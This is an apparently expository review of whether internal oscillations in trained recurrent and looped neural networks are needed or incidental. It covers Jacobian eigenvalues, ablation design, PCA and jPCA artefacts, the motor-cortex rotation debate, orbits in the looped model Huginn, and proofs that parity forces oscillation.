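# Whether oscillations inside trained neural networks are necessary or incidental: evidence from ablation and perturbation

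## What it means for an internal oscillation to be necessary

An artificial neural network oscillates internally when the numbers it carries from one step of a computation to the next follow a recurring pattern, such as alternating between two values, circling, or spiralling around a resting point. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it transforms its input, until the outputs are good, and this often produces oscillations without anyone designing them in. Researchers have found them in agents that play video games and in the puzzle-solving models of 2025 and 2026 that run the same few layers repeatedly before they answer.

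Finding an oscillation is easier than finding out whether the network needs it, and similar oscillations have been interpreted in opposite ways. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) links closed loops of internal activity with success. It studies agents trained on mazes and on the Procgen video games, and those that had adapted to their task always settled into such a loop. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) compares two agent designs on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, and treats the repetitive jitter in the worse design as a sign of "collapse to low-dimensional limit cycles". Both interpretations could be right about their own agents, but the presence of a loop isn't enough to support either. Neuroscience has faced the same ambiguity for longer, since brain rhythms accompany cognition but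 also epileptic seizures and Parkinsonian tremor, as Guevara Erra, Perez Velazquez and Rosenblum (2017) point out in *Neural Synchronization from the Perspective of Non-linear Dynamics*.

### Update rules, resting points and loops

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time. It keeps an internal state $h$, which is just a list of numbers, and at each step it computes a new state from the old one and the current input:

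$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

The function $F$ stays the same throughout; only the state and the input change. A looped model does something very similar with a single problem. It takes the whole input $x$ (a sudoku grid, for example) and applies one block of layers repeatedly to refine its state:

$$z_{i+1} = f(z_i; x).$$

Here each step is a round of refinement, and the input stays the same. A separate part of the network, the readout, turns the state into an output. Mathematically, both kinds of network apply a map repeatedly, so the same terms describe both.

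A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged, $f(z^*; x) = z^*$. Some looped models rely on reaching one. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović et al., 2026) introduces the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) for sudoku, mazes and similar puzzles. The model loops until its state has almost stopped changing, then answers. In a recurrent network, the fixed points depend on the input, so an analyst has to specify which input applies. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) sets the input to zero and also counts states that barely change as fixed points.

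Activity that never comes to rest may repeat. A limit cycle is an isolated closed loop of states, and when it is stable, nearby activity converges to it and keeps going round. Strictly, a smooth loop of this kind belongs to systems that change continuously. A network that updates in steps jumps around the loop, and the size of the jump determines whether it ever returns to exactly the same point. Jumps of 30 degrees bring it back after twelve steps, but jumps of one radian (about 57.3 degrees) never do, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. Motion that keeps circling without exactly repeating in this way is called quasi-periodic. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (Park, Ságodi and Sokół, 2023) explains that when several oscillators have periods that are not rational multiples of one another, their combined activity winds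 densely over the surface of a torus and never repeats. Some authors use "quasi-periodic" more loosely, for any roughly regular cycling.

### How eigenvalues reveal an oscillation

If the state differs from a fixed point by a small deviation $\delta$, the deviation one step later is approximately $J\delta$. The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, describes how a small change in each number of the state affects each number at the next step. Its eigenvalues describe how small deviations evolve, one direction or plane at a time.

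A real eigenvalue of 0.9 means that a deviation in its direction shrinks by a tenth at every step. With −0.9 the deviation shrinks at the same rate but changes sign each time: 1, −0.9, 0.81, −0.73. That is alternation, or a "flip". Complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs,

$$\lambda = r(\cos\omega \pm i\sin\omega),$$

and each pair belongs to a plane in which the deviation turns by the angle $\omega$ per step while its length changes by the factor $r$, the modulus. A full turn takes 360 degrees divided by $\omega$. If $r$ is below 1 the state spirals inward; above 1 it spirals outward. (Much of the neuroscience literature works in continuous time, where stability depends on the sign of the eigenvalue's real part instead, as *From Neuron to Neural Networks dynamics* sets out.) The modulus also gives a time scale, $\tau = |1/\log r|$, the number of steps in which a deviation falls to about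 37% of its size. For $r = 0.9$ this is nine or ten steps. For $r = 0.99$ it is about a hundred, which is long enough for a dying oscillation to look permanent in a short recording.

Trained networks differ a lot in how far their oscillations turn at each step. Park and Rusch (2026) computed Jacobians at the solutions reached by two looped puzzle solvers in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*. In FPRM, the slowest oscillatory mode turned by a median of 179.7 degrees per step, so the state jumps back and forth across its resting point. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which couples a fast and a slow module, the median was 3.9 degrees, or about 92 steps per full turn. Park and Rusch kept only solutions whose slowest mode was oscillatory, so the figures describe the shape of the oscillation, not how common it is.

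The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that the linear approximation matches the real dynamics only near a fixed point, and only if no eigenvalue has a modulus of exactly 1. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) reports that this exception has caused little trouble in practice. It still deserves some attention when studying oscillations, because a spiral stops dying out when the modulus reaches 1.

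What happens at that border is well understood. Let some parameter change gradually until a complex pair crosses the unit circle, the set of complex numbers with modulus 1. Small deviations used to shrink and now they grow. Whether anything contains the growth depends on the nonlinear terms, and Meijer (2019), in *Bifurcations of Maps*, gives the simplest equation that shows how:

$$z \mapsto z\,e^{i\theta}\left(1 + \alpha + d|z|^2\right).$$

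The complex number $z$ is the position in the plane, and $\alpha$ is the distance past the crossing. If $d = -1$, the length of $z$ grows when $|z|^2$ is smaller than $\alpha$ and shrinks when it is larger, so the state ends up circling at radius $\sqrt{\alpha}$ (0.1 when $\alpha$ is 0.01, and 0.2 when $\alpha$ is 0.04). A small closed loop has replaced the resting point, a change called a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. With a positive $d$ no stable loop appears, and a few special angles, such as 90 and 120 degrees, need separate treatment. When a single real eigenvalue passes −1 instead, the analogous result is a lasting alternation between two states.

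This crossing can occur even in small networks. Xu (2012), in *Neimark-Sacker Bifurcation Analysis for a Discrete-Time System of Two Neurons*, found it in a model with two neurons. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, found it in a small trained transformer whose task was to decide whether a signal was positive or negative and to hold on to the decision. As contrary evidence grew, the fixed point for the disfavoured decision lost its stability through a pair of eigenvalues at 0.9886 ± 0.1504i, which corresponds to about 42 steps per rotation. An oscillation can therefore arise because a few eigenvalues cross the stability boundary, even if it serves no purpose.

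### Needed by what, and when

"The oscillation is necessary" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest claim, necessity at run time, is that removing the oscillation from one trained network while it runs makes that network perform worse. A much stronger claim is that no network of a given kind could do the task without oscillating. A proof can establish this, as it does for certain tasks that demand alternation, and a single counterexample refutes it. In Kim's experiment, ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights all reached perfect accuracy on held-out trials, but only one lost stability through a rotating pair. The other nine show that the task did not require this rotation, whatever it did in the one network.

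A trained network can need an oscillation that its task does not require, because the network adapts to its own dynamics during training. Movahedi and colleagues trained FPRM on hard sudokus with and without damping, which moves the state only part of the way to its next value and so reduces oscillation around a fixed point. Networks trained without damping solved 87.2% of the puzzles when tested without it and 83.8% when tested with it. Networks trained and tested with damping solved 90.3%. Damping lowered accuracy when it was added only at test time, but not when it was also used in training, which is the pattern to expect when a network has come to depend on something that the task does not require. The evidence is thin, because there were only three runs per condition, the scatter was about as large as the gap between conditions, and damping shortens every update, including those that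 don't oscillate.

Finally, an oscillation may be necessary during training but dispensable afterwards. Park, Ságodi and Sokół make the best case for this. Standard training calculates how a small change in the network's state at an early step would alter the error at a later one. Near a stable fixed point, such changes die away. With an eigenvalue of modulus 0.9, less than 0.003% of the effect remains after a hundred steps. On a limit cycle, a small change along the direction of travel causes a lasting shift in phase, so the learning signal persists too. Park and colleagues initialized recurrent networks with weights made of small rotation blocks, so that pairs of neurons oscillated before training. Only these networks learned reliably on two difficult benchmarks, which were copying a sequence after a delay and classifying images presented as a sequence.

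They add that training "often reaches solutions without oscillation", with the note "data not shown". If that is right, silencing the oscillation in the finished network would not help explain why the network could learn. Experiments support the benefit for learning, but the only evidence that the oscillation disappears is that remark, so it is plausible but not yet documented that the oscillation is necessary only during training. Oscillations also do not always help training. Movahedi and colleagues suspect that they hinder it in FPRM, where damping may improve the learning signal by keeping the state closer to its fixed point.

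### The motion and what the coordinates hold

A rotation takes place in some plane of the internal state, and that plane may also carry information in the current angle, the radius, the centre of the circle, or the difference in phase between two oscillators. Removing the plane removes all of these along with the rotation, so a loss of performance afterwards does not show that the rotation itself mattered.

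Park and Rusch built a network, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), that needs the numbers that rotate but not their common rotation. It represents each cell of a puzzle by a list of complex numbers, and its design guarantees that multiplying a cell's whole list by a common phase changes neither the answer nor the rest of the computation. This rotation can continue indefinitely while everything else converges. Every number in the state takes part in it, so deleting the rotating numbers would delete the whole state, even though the common rotation has no effect on the answer. The guarantee requires that the rotation affect neither the readout nor the updates to the rest of the state, because a change there could reach the readout later. QRR may also have other oscillations outside this symmetry, which the guarantee does not cover.

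An oscillation can also be necessary when the output is steady. Park, Ságodi and Sokół propose a model of how a fruit fly might keep track of its heading with two oscillators of equal period. The phase difference between them represents the heading. Cells along a delay line respond where spikes from both oscillators arrive together, and a slow average of those responses gives a constant bump of activity. If the oscillators stopped firing, there would be no coincident spikes and the bump would disappear.

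### Rhythms that come from outside

Some oscillations in a network's activity are driven by its input rather than generated by the network itself. For example, suppose a single unit keeps half of its previous value and adds its input, $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$. If the input alternates between +1 and −1, after a few steps the unit alternates between +2/3 and −2/3. Its only eigenvalue is 0.5, which is positive and real, so it has no oscillatory mode. When the input stops, the activity fades without changing sign again.

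Guevara Erra and colleagues distinguish this driven response from a self-sustained oscillation. A self-sustained oscillation continues after the stimulation ends, and a push can permanently shift its phase, whereas the phase of a driven one stays tied to the phase of the input. They warn that seeing a rhythm line up with a stimulus isn't enough to tell the two apart. A third possibility is ringing, in which a disturbance sets off a spiral that dies away because the network's oscillatory mode has modulus below 1. A looped model receives a constant input, so its oscillations must come from the loop, though they may be ringing.

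Agents are harder to classify because their actions change what they see next. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* therefore defines its limit cycles on the joint state of agent and environment, $(s_t, h_t)$. A cycle in the agent's internal state could depend on the game as much as on the weights, and might stop if an experimenter froze the screen. But freezing the screen also removes whatever information it carried, so a drop in score would not show whether the oscillation mattered.

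### One rotation, three readouts

A small example puts most of these distinctions to work. Let the internal state have three numbers, $(a, b, c)$. The pair $(a, b)$ circles the point (4, 0) at a distance of 1, turning 30 degrees per step, and $c$ stays at 0.7:

$$a' = 4 + (a-4)\cos 30^\circ - b\sin 30^\circ,$$
$$b' = (a-4)\sin 30^\circ + b\cos 30^\circ, \qquad c' = c.$$

The eigenvalues are 0.866 ± 0.5i, which have a modulus of exactly 1, and 1 for the third coordinate. From the starting point (5, 0, 0.7), the state moves through (4.87, 0.5, 0.7) and (4.5, 0.87, 0.7) and returns to its start after twelve steps. The first coordinate of the circle's centre is 4, the number the network has to remember on this trial. The centre would be different on another trial.

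Three copies of this network could each have a different readout. A clock divides the angle around the centre, in degrees, by 30 to get the number of steps so far, modulo 12. A store outputs $c$. An averager outputs the mean position in the plane over the last twelve steps. Plots of the internal activity look the same for all three networks, and so do their Jacobians.

At step 15 the state has reached (4, 1), and a researcher intervenes in one of three ways: holding the pair $(a, b)$ where it is, moving it to the centre of the circle and holding it there, or deleting the plane by setting both numbers to zero from then on. By step 32 the outputs are these:

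| Readout | Undisturbed | Held at (4, 1) | Held at the centre | Plane deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 8 | 3 | no angle to measure | 6 |
| Store | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Averager | (4, 0) | (4, 1) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |

The clock computes by rotating its state, while the store doesn't use the plane at all. The averager needs the plane, because its answer is the centre of the circle, but it doesn't need the rotation. Deleting the plane breaks both the clock and the averager, so it can't distinguish them. Holding the state in place also breaks both, which is more surprising because it looks like a clean way to stop a rotation. The averager fails in this case because its state is held away from the centre. Of the three interventions, only moving the state to the centre distinguishes the clock from the averager.

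In the example, $c$ evolves by itself, but in real networks the oscillating coordinates can affect the rest of the state. Park and Rusch measured this effect near the solutions of FPRM and HRM and found it strong enough to delay settling. A readout that ignores the oscillating plane may therefore still depend on it indirectly, through the other coordinates.

### What a decisive test has to do

Different claims of necessity need different tests. Intervening on a running network tests whether the network needs the oscillation at run time. It provides little evidence about whether the task requires oscillation. That question has to be answered with a proof or with a network that succeeds without oscillating. Intervening on a running network also provides almost no evidence about whether learning requires the oscillation, which has to be tested by changing the oscillation during training.

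To answer the run-time question, an intervention should stop the oscillation while preserving everything else held in the same coordinates. This requires knowing the centre of the oscillation, or at least trying candidate centres, and checking afterwards that the motion stopped. The intervention should initially leave the rest of the state unchanged, then let the network run on so that indirect effects can appear. If the input may be driving the rhythm, the intervention has to separate the input's timing from its content. The experiment also needs a matched control, a change of the same size to something that does not oscillate, because networks can fail simply from being in a state that never occurred in training.

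The measurements have to cover the cases in which the oscillation could matter. If the clock is frozen at angle zero and tested only at steps 12, 24 and 36, its output will be correct every time, and the oscillation will seem unnecessary. The timing of the intervention also matters. Suppressing FPRM's alternation reduced accuracy by 5.9 percentage points when Park and Rusch began before the answer had stabilised, but did not reduce it when they began afterwards.

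## What plots of internal activity can and cannot show

Most reports of an internal oscillation begin with a plot of the network's state. The state may hold thousands of numbers, so researchers compress them before plotting, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the recorded states vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the state's position along two of these directions over time gives a curve, which forms a ring if the state circles in that plane.

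A frequency spectrum describes a single number that changes over time as a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. A regular rhythm gives a narrow peak, but high power at some frequency doesn't guarantee regular repetition. Myrov, Siebenhühner and colleagues, in *Rhythmicity of neuronal oscillations delineates their cortical and spectral architecture* (2024), point out that spectral methods measure a signal's amplitude, not how rhythmic it is. They propose measuring rhythmicity by comparing the signal's phase with its phase at later times.

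Researchers can also mistake slow noise for a rhythm. Suppose that at every step a unit keeps 0.9 of its previous value and adds fresh noise. It has no oscillatory mode, yet its expected power at a period of 60 steps is almost ten times what the same numbers would have in random order. Testing its spectrum against shuffled time points will probably show a "significant" slow rhythm, because shuffling removes the slowness along with any oscillation. A fairer test compares the spectrum with that of equally slow noise. *Monte Carlo SSA* applies this kind of test to two historical temperature records and concludes that earlier analyses had considerably overestimated the evidence for climate cycles lasting years or decades.

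### Fitting a rotation to the activity

Churchland and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, introduced a method called jPCA that looks for rotation directly. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, describe the steps. The analyst averages each neuron's firing rate over repetitions of a movement, normalises the rates and reduces them to six principal components, $X$. The change from each time point to the next gives the velocity $\dot X$. Two linear regressions then predict velocity from position:

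$$\dot X = MX, \qquad \dot X = M_{\text{skew}}X \quad\text{with}\quad M_{\text{skew}}^{\top} = -M_{\text{skew}}.$$

The first matrix can be anything. The second has to be skew-symmetric, which in two dimensions means

$$M_{\text{skew}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\omega \\ \omega & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With this matrix the velocity is at right angles to the position, so the state can turn around the centre but can't move toward or away from it. The eigenvalues are $\pm i\omega$, and the eigenvectors of the full six-dimensional matrix define three planes of rotation. To judge the fit, analysts divide the variance that the skew-symmetric regression explains by the variance that the unrestricted one explains. A ratio of 1 means pure rotation predicts the velocity as well as any linear rule could.

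The jPCA regression returns planes of rotation for any data, so the planes alone are not evidence of oscillation. It can also miss real oscillations, because it estimates velocity from the difference between successive points. When a point moves around a circle by an angle $\theta$ per step, the skew-symmetric fit explains a share $(1+\cos\theta)/2$ of the variance in those differences, which is 93% at 30 degrees and zero at 180 degrees. This does not matter for firing rates sampled every ten milliseconds, because they change gradually. But jPCA would barely detect the oscillation in the sudoku solver FPRM, whose state nearly reverses at every step.

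### The dispute over motor cortex

Churchland and colleagues analysed activity in the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys reaching for targets. Over about 200 milliseconds around the onset of movement-related activity, the population's state rotated in the same direction for every reach, including reaches in opposite directions. This was unexpected because a reach is not a periodic movement. The researchers proposed that preparation sets the initial state, and that the cortex then runs as a dynamical system whose oscillations supply the components of muscle activity. The rotation is brief, however. In the version of this model that Michaels and colleagues simulated, the faster of two oscillators ran at 2.8 cycles per second, so it completed little more than half a turn in 200 milliseconds.

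An older view holds that each neuron encodes some feature of the movement, such as its velocity. Churchland and colleagues had found only weak rotations in models of this kind, but those models gave every neuron the same delay. Michaels and colleagues let the delays vary. They simulated 200 unconnected neurons whose activity rose and fell once per reach, with a strength that depended on the direction. None of the neurons oscillated, but jPCA gave a rotation ratio of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for recordings from one of Churchland's monkeys. (The first two planes did hold more of the variance in the recordings, 56% against 30%.)

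To tell the two explanations apart, Michaels and colleagues shuffled each neuron's activity among the different reaches, independently of the other neurons. In the oscillator model, each reach has its own phase and amplitude, which all the neurons share, so the shuffle should destroy the rotation. In the delay model it should matter less, because every neuron keeps its delay. At first the shuffle destroyed the rotation in both models, because it also disrupted the correlations between neurons. The researchers therefore kept exchanging pairs of reaches, accepting only exchanges that brought the correlations closer to the original, until the match reached 95%.

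Rotation then returned in the delay model, where the original data were no more rotational than the shuffled versions (p = 0.71). The monkey data, however, were more rotational than their shuffled versions (p < 0.001). This is good evidence that varied delays alone don't explain the recordings. But as Michaels and colleagues acknowledge, the test would miss a real rotation if the oscillators had the same phase in every reach.

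In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) reexamined the recordings by looking at individual neurons. They sorted 218 neurons by when each one's average activity peaked, and found that a wave of activity passed through the population in roughly the same order in all 108 reaching conditions. They then averaged the early, intermediate and late neurons separately and plotted the three averages against one another, which produced curves much like the published rotations without using jPCA. Shuffling the conditions independently for each neuron barely changed the curves, and plots of the principal components also stayed curved.

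On the shuffled data, jPCA itself returned only noise. By default, it first subtracts each neuron's average over all conditions, and after the shuffle the conditions differed little from one another. The circles reappeared when Lebedev and colleagues turned off the subtraction, or when they left it on but delayed the activity in half the conditions by 100 milliseconds.

Churchland and colleagues used the subtraction to remove whatever all reaches have in common, so that any rotation would have to come from the differences between them. On this view, jPCA correctly found no rotation in the shuffled data. Lebedev and colleagues regard the subtraction as arbitrary and the noise as a numerical failure, since the data still contained an obvious sequence. Their stronger evidence is the delay experiment, in which starting half of the movements later produced circles despite the subtraction, even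 though a delay adds no oscillator. Simulated neurons that each fired in a single bump of random height also produced circles when they peaked one after another, but not when they all peaked together.

The shuffles have also become stricter. In *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024) report that a later group criticised the earlier shuffles for damaging the data instead of testing for simple explanations, and that this group used its own procedure to confirm that simpler features of the data did not account for the dynamical structure. Kuzmina and colleagues argue that rotations and travelling waves are usually the same phenomenon described in two ways.

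There is a good case that the recordings contain more than an accidental set of delays, but a weaker one that the cortex generates the rotation through its own wiring. Kuzmina and colleagues cite a study in which simulated networks produced rotations whether or not they were trained with recurrent connections, so even a rotation that passes the strictest shuffle test could have several causes.

In *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, Zhang, Liu and Chen (2021) trained recurrent networks to judge either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on a cue shown before a delay. jPCA plots showed strong rotation. The units also fired in sequence during the delay, and training had strengthened the connections from earlier-peaking units to later-peaking ones more than the reverse connections. Zhang and colleagues interpret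 the rotation as a by-product of this sequence. That seems a reasonable explanation of the plot, but the sequence itself might still be useful for the task.

### A loop drawn by a single bump

*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) names the general problem, which is that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that merely change smoothly, or from brief signals shifted in time relative to one another. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses these results and compares PCA with a low-pass filter. Slow waves efficiently describe most of the variance in a smooth signal, whatever produced the signal.

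The effect of time shifts follows from a short calculation in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016). Let every neuron respond with the same bump $z(t)$, scaled by $a_i$ and shifted by a small time $\tau_i$. Then

$$y_i(t) = a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t).$$

Without the shifts, the whole population's activity would move back and forth along one line. The shifts add a second direction, in which activity follows the slope of the bump, $z'$. For $z = e^{-t^2/2}$, the height and slope at times −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3 are approximately (0.01, 0.03), (0.61, 0.61), (1, 0), (0.61, −0.61) and (0.01, −0.03). Plotted against each other, they form a loop that starts and ends near the origin and passes through (1, 0), even though each neuron fired only once.

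Smoothness can have a similar effect even without a common bump. If the similarity between the states at two times depends only on how far apart the times are, the similarity matrix has the same value along each diagonal. The eigenvectors of a large matrix of this kind are close to sine and cosine waves, and they give the time courses of the principal components.

### A random walk that draws a loop

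An extreme case is a path with no pattern at all. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a random walk, in which every step adds an independent random displacement:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t.$$

They wanted to understand plots of how a network's weights move during training, but the mathematics applies equally to internal states. Let the walk have $n$ steps with a root-mean-square length of 1, in a space with far more dimensions than steps. For long walks, the position along the $k$-th principal component and that component's share of the variance approach

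$$c_k(t) = \frac{\sqrt{2n}}{\pi k}\cos\frac{\pi k t}{n}, \qquad \rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

When principal component analysis is applied to a high-dimensional random walk, the projection onto each component is a cosine over time. The first component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%, so a plot of the first two captures about three-quarters of the variance even though the data are only accumulated random noise. High explained variance is therefore not evidence that the plot shows a mechanism.

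For a walk of 600 steps, the formula gives these positions:

| Step | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 200 | 5.5 | −2.8 | −3.7 |
| 300 | 0 | −5.5 | 0 |
| 400 | −5.5 | −2.8 | 3.7 |
| 500 | −9.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 600 | −11.0 | 5.5 | −3.7 |

Plotting component 1 against component 2 gives a U-shaped curve. Plotting component 2 against component 3 gives a loop that passes through (2.8, 0) at step 100 and again at step 500, but the walk has not returned to its earlier state. Four hundred independent steps separate the two states, so they lie about 20 units apart in the full space. The second plot doesn't show this separation because nearly all of it is along component 1.

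Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found curves that closely matched the formula. They also added a pull towards a resting point, shrinking the state by a fixed proportion before each random step. The components still looked like sine waves, although a gentle pull of this kind creates no oscillatory mode. So PCA can make noisy activity around an ordinary fixed point look wavelike.

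*The purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same warning to transformers. Many networks add each layer's output to what the previous layers have accumulated, so their activations can drift from layer to layer like a random walk. The post argues that a plot resembling a random walk does not yet show a pattern in how the layers process data.

### Orbits in a looped language model

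Huginn, a looped language model from 2025 with 3.5 billion parameters, runs its loop before it predicts each token (a word or part of a word). Each token has its own internal state. Training rewarded good predictions and did not require the states to settle or circle.

Huginn's developers examined these states in a handful of prompts. They computed one PCA over the trajectories of all the tokens in a text, then plotted individual tokens on the first six components, paired into three planes. Many tokens converged to a fixed point, but in a maths question about someone who makes a 3 egg omelette every morning, the state of the token "3" soon began to circle in all three planes. They often saw orbits on words such as "makes" and "thinks", which shape the structure of the response, while the pieces of the name "Goethe" in a literary question settled without circling. In a request for help with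 building a bomb, the token "wrong" drifted steadily in one direction.

They also restarted the loop from up to five different initial states. For the tokens they plotted, the trajectories quickly converged on the same fixed point or the same orbit. This is the best evidence that the orbits are more than an effect of PCA, because independent random walks would end in different places. The cosine formula also doesn't directly apply when one PCA covers many tokens' paths.

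A slowly fading spiral is harder to exclude. The developers ran the model for up to 128 iterations to estimate where each state would end up, and a mode with modulus 0.999 still has 88% of its radius at that point. Restarted trajectories could nearly coincide on such a spiral if its size depended more on the text than on the initial state. One token's orbit may also come from another token, because each token's update depends on the states of earlier tokens, which are changing too. A single circling state could therefore drive several others.

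The orbits' function is a matter of conjecture. The developers suggested that they might serve a purpose similar to the periodic patterns other researchers found in transformers trained on arithmetic, and that the steady drifts might count iterations, but they did not stop an orbit to see whether the answer changed. Such orbits later proved rare, which makes a general role in the model's reasoning less likely but doesn't rule out a role on particular tokens.

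### Checking a plotted loop

Recording for longer can help show whether an apparent oscillation is real. In the random walk, component 3 completes one and a half cycles in 600 steps, and it would still complete one and a half if the walk lasted 1,200, so its apparent period grows with the length of the recording. A network that turns 30 degrees per step has a period of twelve steps regardless of the recording's length. Several turns at a stable period are therefore much more convincing evidence of oscillation than a single arc.

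The full state should also return, so states one period apart should be closer together than states half a period apart, measured over all the coordinates and not just the two in the plot. Kuzmina and colleagues recommend measuring how sharply the trajectory bends before projecting it, because they found that PCA can exaggerate bends or reverse the direction of turning. It also helps to look at individual units, because Michaels and colleagues note that the higher components can contain patterns that no single neuron shows. A plot of the units sorted by peak time will reveal a passing wave.

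Any statistical test for oscillation needs artificial data that match the recording's smoothness and correlations but contain no oscillation. If the artificial data also produce loops of the same size, the loop in the real data is weak evidence of oscillation.

Artificial networks allow further tests that are rarely possible with brain recordings. Researchers can restart the network from many states, hold its input constant and compute the eigenvalues of its Jacobian. The noisy unit with an eigenvalue of 0.9 would fail the last test. When the network controls an agent, researchers also have to consider whether a repeating environment is driving the cycle.

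A loop that passes all these checks is real, but the network may still not use it. The clock, the store and the averager described earlier would all get the same results on these checks, since they differ only in their readouts. PCA cannot reveal this difference, because it ranks directions by how much the state varies along them, whether or not the readout uses them. The readout may ignore the largest rotation and depend on a component too small to see in a plot.

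Being able to decode a phase from a network's activity does not show that the network uses that phase. Lebedev and colleagues used linear regression to produce a circle from motor cortex recordings, and then a figure of eight. Both fits worked on held-out reaches, although no one thinks the monkey uses a figure of eight to move its arm.

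## Tasks that provably force a network to oscillate

For a few tasks, we can prove from the definition of the task alone that any network that solves it must oscillate. The simplest is parity. The network reads zeros and ones, one at a time, and after each one outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. If the input is all ones, the correct output alternates between odd and even. The output depends only on the network's internal state, so no state that occurs after an odd number of ones can also occur after an even number. The network therefore has to alternate between two separate sets of states for as long as the ones continue.

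This does not quite prove that the state oscillates, because a network could keep a running total of the ones and leave the readout to check whether the total is odd. The state would then move in one direction forever. As Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, the total after $t$ ones needs about $\log_2 t$ bits, so it eventually outgrows any fixed number format. If the state has only finitely many possible values, a long enough run of ones must return it to an earlier value, after which the same updates repeat in a cycle. The length of the cycle must be even, or each state in it would give the wrong output on every other pass.

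The same reasoning applies to counting modulo $m$, where the cycle's length must be a multiple of $m$. One solution rotates the state by $360/m$ degrees for each 1 in the input and leaves it unchanged for each 0, so the rotation is 180 degrees for parity and 120 degrees for counting modulo 3. The proof requires the state to cycle, but not to move around a circle, since a nonlinear network could also count modulo 3 by jumping between three points on a line.

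Because these tasks can't be solved without oscillation, a network that solves them also needs its oscillation while it runs. If an experimenter froze the whole state during a run of ones, the output would stop changing and would be right only half the time for parity and one time in $m$ for counting modulo $m$.

### Which eigenvalues rule out parity

Whether a particular architecture can produce the required cycle is a separate question. It became a practical one with linear recurrent networks, which some recent language models use instead of attention or alongside it. Their update is

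$$H_t = A(x_t)\,H_{t-1} + B(x_t).$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ can depend on the current input in complicated ways, but the update only multiplies the old state by $A$. This lets hardware process a whole training sequence in parallel. In Mamba, a widely used design, $A$ is diagonal and its entries lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a recurrent network's state is a single number, updated on a run of ones by $h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + b$. If $a$ is between 0 and 1, the state approaches a resting value from one side. If $a = 1$, it changes by the same amount at each step, and if $a$ is larger, it diverges. The state goes back and forth only if $a$ is negative, which a range of 0 to 1 rules out. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) gives a minimal solution to parity in which the state starts at 1 and changes sign whenever the input is a one.

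In *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) proved that if numbers have a fixed number of fractional bits, diagonal networks with no negative entries cannot recognise parity at every input length, however many layers they have. Grazzi and colleagues extended the result to non-diagonal matrices, proving that a finite-precision network with finitely many layers can solve parity at every length only if $A(x)$ has a negative or complex eigenvalue in at least one layer for at least one input.

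Their proof looks at a run of $k$ ones, where the state depends on powers of the single matrix $A(1)$. The entries of those powers are sums of terms of the form

$$c_i\binom{k}{m_i}\lambda_i^{\,k-m_i},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are eigenvalues. If none of them is negative or complex, the fastest-growing term eventually dominates, and the rounded state stops changing. The first layer then sends a constant signal to the second, which settles for the same reason, and so on up the stack.

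Negative eigenvalues let a layer settle at different values on even and odd steps, but it can alternate between only two values. Grazzi and colleagues proved that counting modulo $m$ requires complex eigenvalues when $m$ is not a power of two. In the first layer, a single matrix $A(x)$ must have a complex eigenvalue. In the second layer, it is enough for a product of two matrices to have one, because the first layer can alternate and so make the second apply two different matrices in turn. For example, reflecting the plane in one line and then in another 60 degrees away rotates it by 120 degrees. Powers of two are an exception because each extra layer can double the period.

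These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The older design S4D allows complex eigenvalues, but its matrix is the same for every input, so its state keeps rotating when the input is zero, even though the count should not change. Khavari, Shakerinava and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* that stacking S4D layers with Mamba layers does not help. They conclude that a diagonal network needs both input dependence and negative eigenvalues in the same layer, so it must be able to oscillate or stop oscillating depending on the input.

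Sarrof and colleagues also showed that, among the languages a finite-state machine can recognise, networks without negative entries can model exactly those that do not require counting modulo some number. One such language consists of the strings 01, 0101, 010101 and so on. A network checking one of these strings may well alternate too, but the input drives that alternation.

### Training networks with and without the missing eigenvalues

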